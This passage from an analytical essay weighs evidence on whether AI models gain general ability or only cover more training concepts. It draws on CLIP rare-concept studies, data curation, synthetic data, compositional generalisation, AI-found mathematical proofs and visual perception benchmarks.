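The test closest to Udandarao's own field comes from DatologyAI, a data-curation company. For *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), its researchers trained pairs of models that answer questions about images. The models in each pair had the same design, training procedure and compute, and differed only in their data. One trained on a public collection of about 10 million examples, and the other on a version of it that DatologyAI had deduplicated, filtered, rebalanced and supplemented with synthetic examples. Each model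 trained on 25 billion tokens.

At 2 billion parameters, the curated data raised the average over 20 public benchmarks by 11.7 points. This overstates the general benefit, since 11 of the benchmarks had guided the choice of data. The other nine all improved, and their average rose 7.2 points, from 52.2% to 59.4%. Much of the gain on the 11 came from four tests of locating things in a picture, and without those four the gain was 4.8 points.

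A seven-point gain with no extra training compute is still large. If the CLIP slope of about 6 points per tenfold increase in examples applied here, which is far from certain, it would equal the gain from using more than ten times as many examples. But the models started from a language model and an image encoder that others had already trained on far larger datasets. The study therefore shows how much curation improves the stage that joins the two, but it doesn't measure how much data a model needs in total. The seven points are also an average, so performance on rare concepts may not have improved.

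### Price and synthetic data

Strictly speaking, data never runs out, because people can always write, film or buy more. Skeptics of scaling made this point in 2024, and they expected each addition to cost more than the last, particularly as copyright holders began to ask for payment. As an extreme case, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that hiring ten million people to type full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

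The publication Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Much of what they want is specialist work, which takes time to get even when companies can pay for it. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, says there are only so many top experts to hire for this work.

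The skeptics of 2024 also doubted that synthetic data could expand the supply of training data. They thought developers used it to fill gaps in mathematics, code or less common languages, and that generating text in bulk would not substitute for more human text. Epoch's researchers were much more hopeful. They noted that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, but they considered it one of the most promising ways around a shortage, partly because models can produce so much of it.

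The skeptics' doubt about volume has not held up well. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems in the reasoning training of its R1 model and generated trillions of tokens from them. Beren Millidge writes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. There is also some evidence for plain factual text. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists the published recipe of an open model whose developers had a language model rephrase their texts, which worked better than repeating them.

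The skeptics were closer to right about where synthetic text works, since its big successes are still in fields with checkable answers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does not test whether synthetic text can enlarge a general training set without making models worse, though it calls the question crucial.

Useful training images of rare things are hard to generate, because the generator has to be able to draw them accurately. When Udandarao and colleagues asked three image generators to draw concepts from their rare list, the models often drew the wrong bird and failed to draw an ocarina. Training another model on those pictures would give it more examples labeled "ocarina" but teach it to associate the word with the wrong object.

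## Do models gain general ability or only cover more concepts?

On the coverage reading of Udandarao's result, a model does well only on concepts that appear often enough in its training data. The paper's own data can test this. If only the number of examples of a concept matters, fifty pictures of a wormsnake should help about as much in a dataset of 3 million image-text pairs as in one of 400 million. But if a model also learns things that carry over from one concept to another, such as which markings distinguish snakes, the fifty pictures should help more in the larger dataset.

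### The same frequency in a larger dataset

An appendix by Udandarao and colleagues gives the accuracy of one network design, ViT-B-16, after training on each of four datasets.

| Training pairs containing the concept | CC-3M (%) | CC-12M (%) | YFCC-15M (%) | LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 4.3 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 51.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 52.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 57.1 |
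| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 70.7 |

Along each row, the number of examples per concept stays roughly the same while the rest of the dataset changes. Scores differ widely across a row, although the strict coverage reading predicts that they would be similar. On concepts with one to ten examples, accuracy is 12.0% after training on CC-3M and 52.1% after training on LAION-400M. The LAION-400M model even did better on those concepts than the CC-3M model did on concepts with thousands of examples.

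Transfer between concepts is the natural explanation. A model that has seen many birds and read many bird names needs few examples to recognize another kind of warbler. The table doesn't prove this, because the counts are strict. A picture captioned "my old Volvo" isn't counted for the class "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", although the model can learn from it.

If the search missed the same share of examples everywhere, it would affect all four columns equally and the gap would remain. But a concept found fewer than ten times in 400 million pairs may well be one that the search handles badly, whereas one found that rarely in 3 million pairs may simply be rare. Even so, the undercount would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. At the CC-3M model's slope of about 9 points per tenfold increase, 40 points correspond to roughly 25,000 times as many examples. The search could have undercounted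 a few awkwardly named classes by that much, but hardly a whole bin on average.

The bins also hold different concepts in each dataset. Concepts still rare in LAION-400M should be harder than those rare in CC-3M, which would make the table understate transfer. But the two groups may also come from different tests, and a guess is much more likely to be right with ten possible answers than with five hundred.

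The datasets also differ in more than size. YFCC-15M is slightly larger than CC-12M, yet its model scored 11 points lower on the most frequent concepts, probably because so many of its captions don't describe the picture. LAION's captions match their images better than those of the other three, and models trained on larger datasets usually train for more steps. Better captions and longer training must account for some of the 40 points. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is more direct evidence of transfer, because a text encoder pretrained elsewhere helped a model with classes that barely appeared in its training data.

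LAION-400M is about 133 times the size of CC-3M, so a concept with five examples in CC-3M would have about 670 in LAION-400M if its share stayed the same. According to the table, accuracy on that concept would rise from 12.0% to 61.3%, a gain of 49 points, while the slope within the CC-3M model would give a gain of only 19. Forecasts that extrapolate from the slope within a single finished model will therefore probably overestimate how much data the next gain requires when the whole dataset grows.

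### Rare concepts in stronger models

"Let It Wag!", the test of 290 rare concepts, shows how much performance improves with stronger models where examples are scarce. Udandarao and colleagues collected its 130,000 images by searching Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo for pictures dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with the training data. They then tested 40 CLIP models on it. Five of the results are below.

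| Model and training data | ImageNet (%) | "Let It Wag!" (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-3M | 20.1 | 3.7 | 16.4 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI's private dataset | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 66.6 | 41.8 | 24.8 |
| ViT-bigG-14, LAION-2B | 80.1 | 63.5 | 16.6 |
| ViT-H-14, DataComp-DFN | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

The paper's text says accuracy is up to 20 points lower on the rare concepts than on ImageNet, but its full results include several gaps above 30. It also reports a slope of 1.58 for the high-capacity models, so each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. The best of the 40 models, a DataComp-DFN model, has a fairly small gap.

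The two models trained on LAION-2B are the most useful pair for separating general ability from concept coverage. Because they share a dataset, neither had more pictures of wormsnakes to learn from. The larger model, with 2.5 billion parameters against 151 million, scored 22 points higher on the rare concepts. Most of that gap must come from better use of the same examples, whether because of the bigger network or differences in training.

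However, the larger model made 40% fewer errors than the smaller one on ImageNet and 37% fewer on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!". This general improvement reduced errors on common and rare concepts by about the same proportion, so the larger model isn't really catching up on rare ones. The gap in points between the two tests shrank mainly because ImageNet scores were already high and had less room to rise.

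Training data still matters. A model trained on Google's WebLI collection ties with the DataComp-DFN model on ImageNet, at 83.4%, but scores 67.3% on the rare concepts, nearly five points below the DataComp-DFN model. All 40 models date from 2024 or earlier. The "rare" concepts are only relatively rare, since half have about 98 or more matching pairs in LAION-400M and a few, such as the partridge, have more than 9,000.

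### New combinations of familiar objects

Wiedemer and colleagues used 945 nouns from two retrieval datasets to test how well CLIP handles new combinations of objects, such as a hat on a tractor. They kept only test samples whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data, but never all in the same image-text pair.

When the model had to find an image for a caption, 17% to 44% of the samples counted as new combinations, depending on the training dataset, compared with 89% to 98% when it had to find a caption for an image. Photographs contain many background objects that captions mention only occasionally, so the exact set of objects in a photograph is nearly always new.

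CLIP put the right image among its top ten about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse on new combinations when it had to find the caption, but still well. Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict its success from how often it had seen each object separately. They used the geometric mean,

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

where each *f* is the number of training pairs that contain one of the objects. If hats appear 100,000 times and tractors 1,000 times, the average is 10,000. With only 10 tractors it falls to 1,000, and it would take 10 million hats to bring it back to 10,000. The rarest object holds back the whole combination, which is why the authors recommend balancing how often objects occur.

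So CLIP still needs examples of each part, but not of every combination. This counts against the strict coverage reading, and it makes the roughly 8 million possible pairs of concepts in the original study much less worrying.

The task is an easy form of composition, though. A search engine could find the hat on the tractor by looking for hats and keeping the pictures that also have a tractor, without detecting which object is on top. Wiedemer and colleagues use much the same example to justify their formula. They expect less predictable results when a model must match each of several objects with the right property, as with a red cube beside a blue ball. They also define "new" loosely. A picture of five objects counts as new even if the model has often seen four of them together, which probably accounts for part of the 89% to 98%.

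### Facts and procedures in language models

Udandarao's paper uses some methods from earlier research on language models, which had already found the same pattern for rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. It gained about ten points per tenfold increase in documents, much like the smaller CLIP models did. Accuracy depended far less on these counts when models could look up documents.

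BLOOM is long outdated, but there's little reason to expect reasoning to remove this effect. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthplace from general principles. Transfer helps least with facts, which a model has to either learn from its data or search for.

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to inputs it has never seen, since the steps are the same. Early language models fell well short of that. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding steps were identical. Their follow-up found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. But o1 still did better on likely text than on unlikely text, so training it to reason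 had weakened the effect of frequency without removing it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each document in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from question to question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For reasoning questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to be influential each time. Those documents usually showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code, and seldom contained the answer.

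This is good evidence that the models reuse methods. But the questions were simple, and the sample covered only a small part of the training data, so an answer could have been in a document the researchers didn't examine. The evidence also doesn't show whether a method must appear many times before a model learns it. If so, something like the coverage reading would hold for methods, though one well-learned method applies to an unlimited number of cases.

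### Proofs that did not exist before

Open mathematical problems make a cleaner test, because no training dataset contains the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

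It is one of many such cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people working with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest.

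Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. This doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples, which rewards speed more than understanding.

None of this can be recall of known answers, but recombination of known methods explains a good deal of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thinks "could not be farther apart" both use a favorite technique of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Similarly, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So the parts were probably in the training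 data, and the new work lay in choosing and connecting them, as it does in much of human mathematics.

If this is coverage, it is a kind that doesn't require an example of every case. Marcus worried that developers would forever have to add examples of unusual cases. Problems that nobody has solved are about as unusual as cases get, and the models solved many of them without any example of a solution.

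We still can't tell from these results what pretraining alone would yield. Models like these are also trained with reinforcement learning, and they reason at great length. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. Most came from a single prompt, but Alpöge guided Claude for months. The success rate was also low, at 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, though that is astonishing for problems this hard. A forecast based on pretraining data would have missed most of this progress, because much of it came from other stages.

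Mathematics also has an advantage over most subjects because a computer can check the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. That ability would be very broad, but it would not cover everything in Udandarao's tests. For example, a model that has never seen or read about a Kentucky warbler cannot work out what one looks like by reasoning.

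### Mistakes on everyday pictures

Vision has improved less evenly than mathematics. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Samuel Albanie, one of Udandarao's co-authors in 2024, worked on this test.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four versions of a question right in each of four attempts, they averaged 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

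That 73% is a share of the remaining errors, not an error rate, and it partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses but can't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

Other tests found bigger failures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 9 of 85 problems, while Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1%. There were only five problems of each type, and the scores predate the newest models, but the gap is too large to be noise. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions in seven categories, also found consistent weaknesses on things that people see easily.

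None of these tests requires rare names, so they don't update the "Let It Wag!" scores. They do bear on the coverage reading, because they show errors that concept frequency, as Udandarao and his co-authors measured it, can't explain. Coffee mugs must be among the most photographed objects on the web, so a model that miscounts them isn't failing for lack of mug pictures.

A defender of the coverage reading could answer that the task itself is rare, because hardly any captions record how many mugs have no steam. That may be right. Captions usually name what is in a picture and leave out most of the details, so a larger crawl might add billions of images of mugs but very few examples of counting them. To test this, researchers would have to count the skills that training examples exercise, which is much harder than searching captions for a noun.
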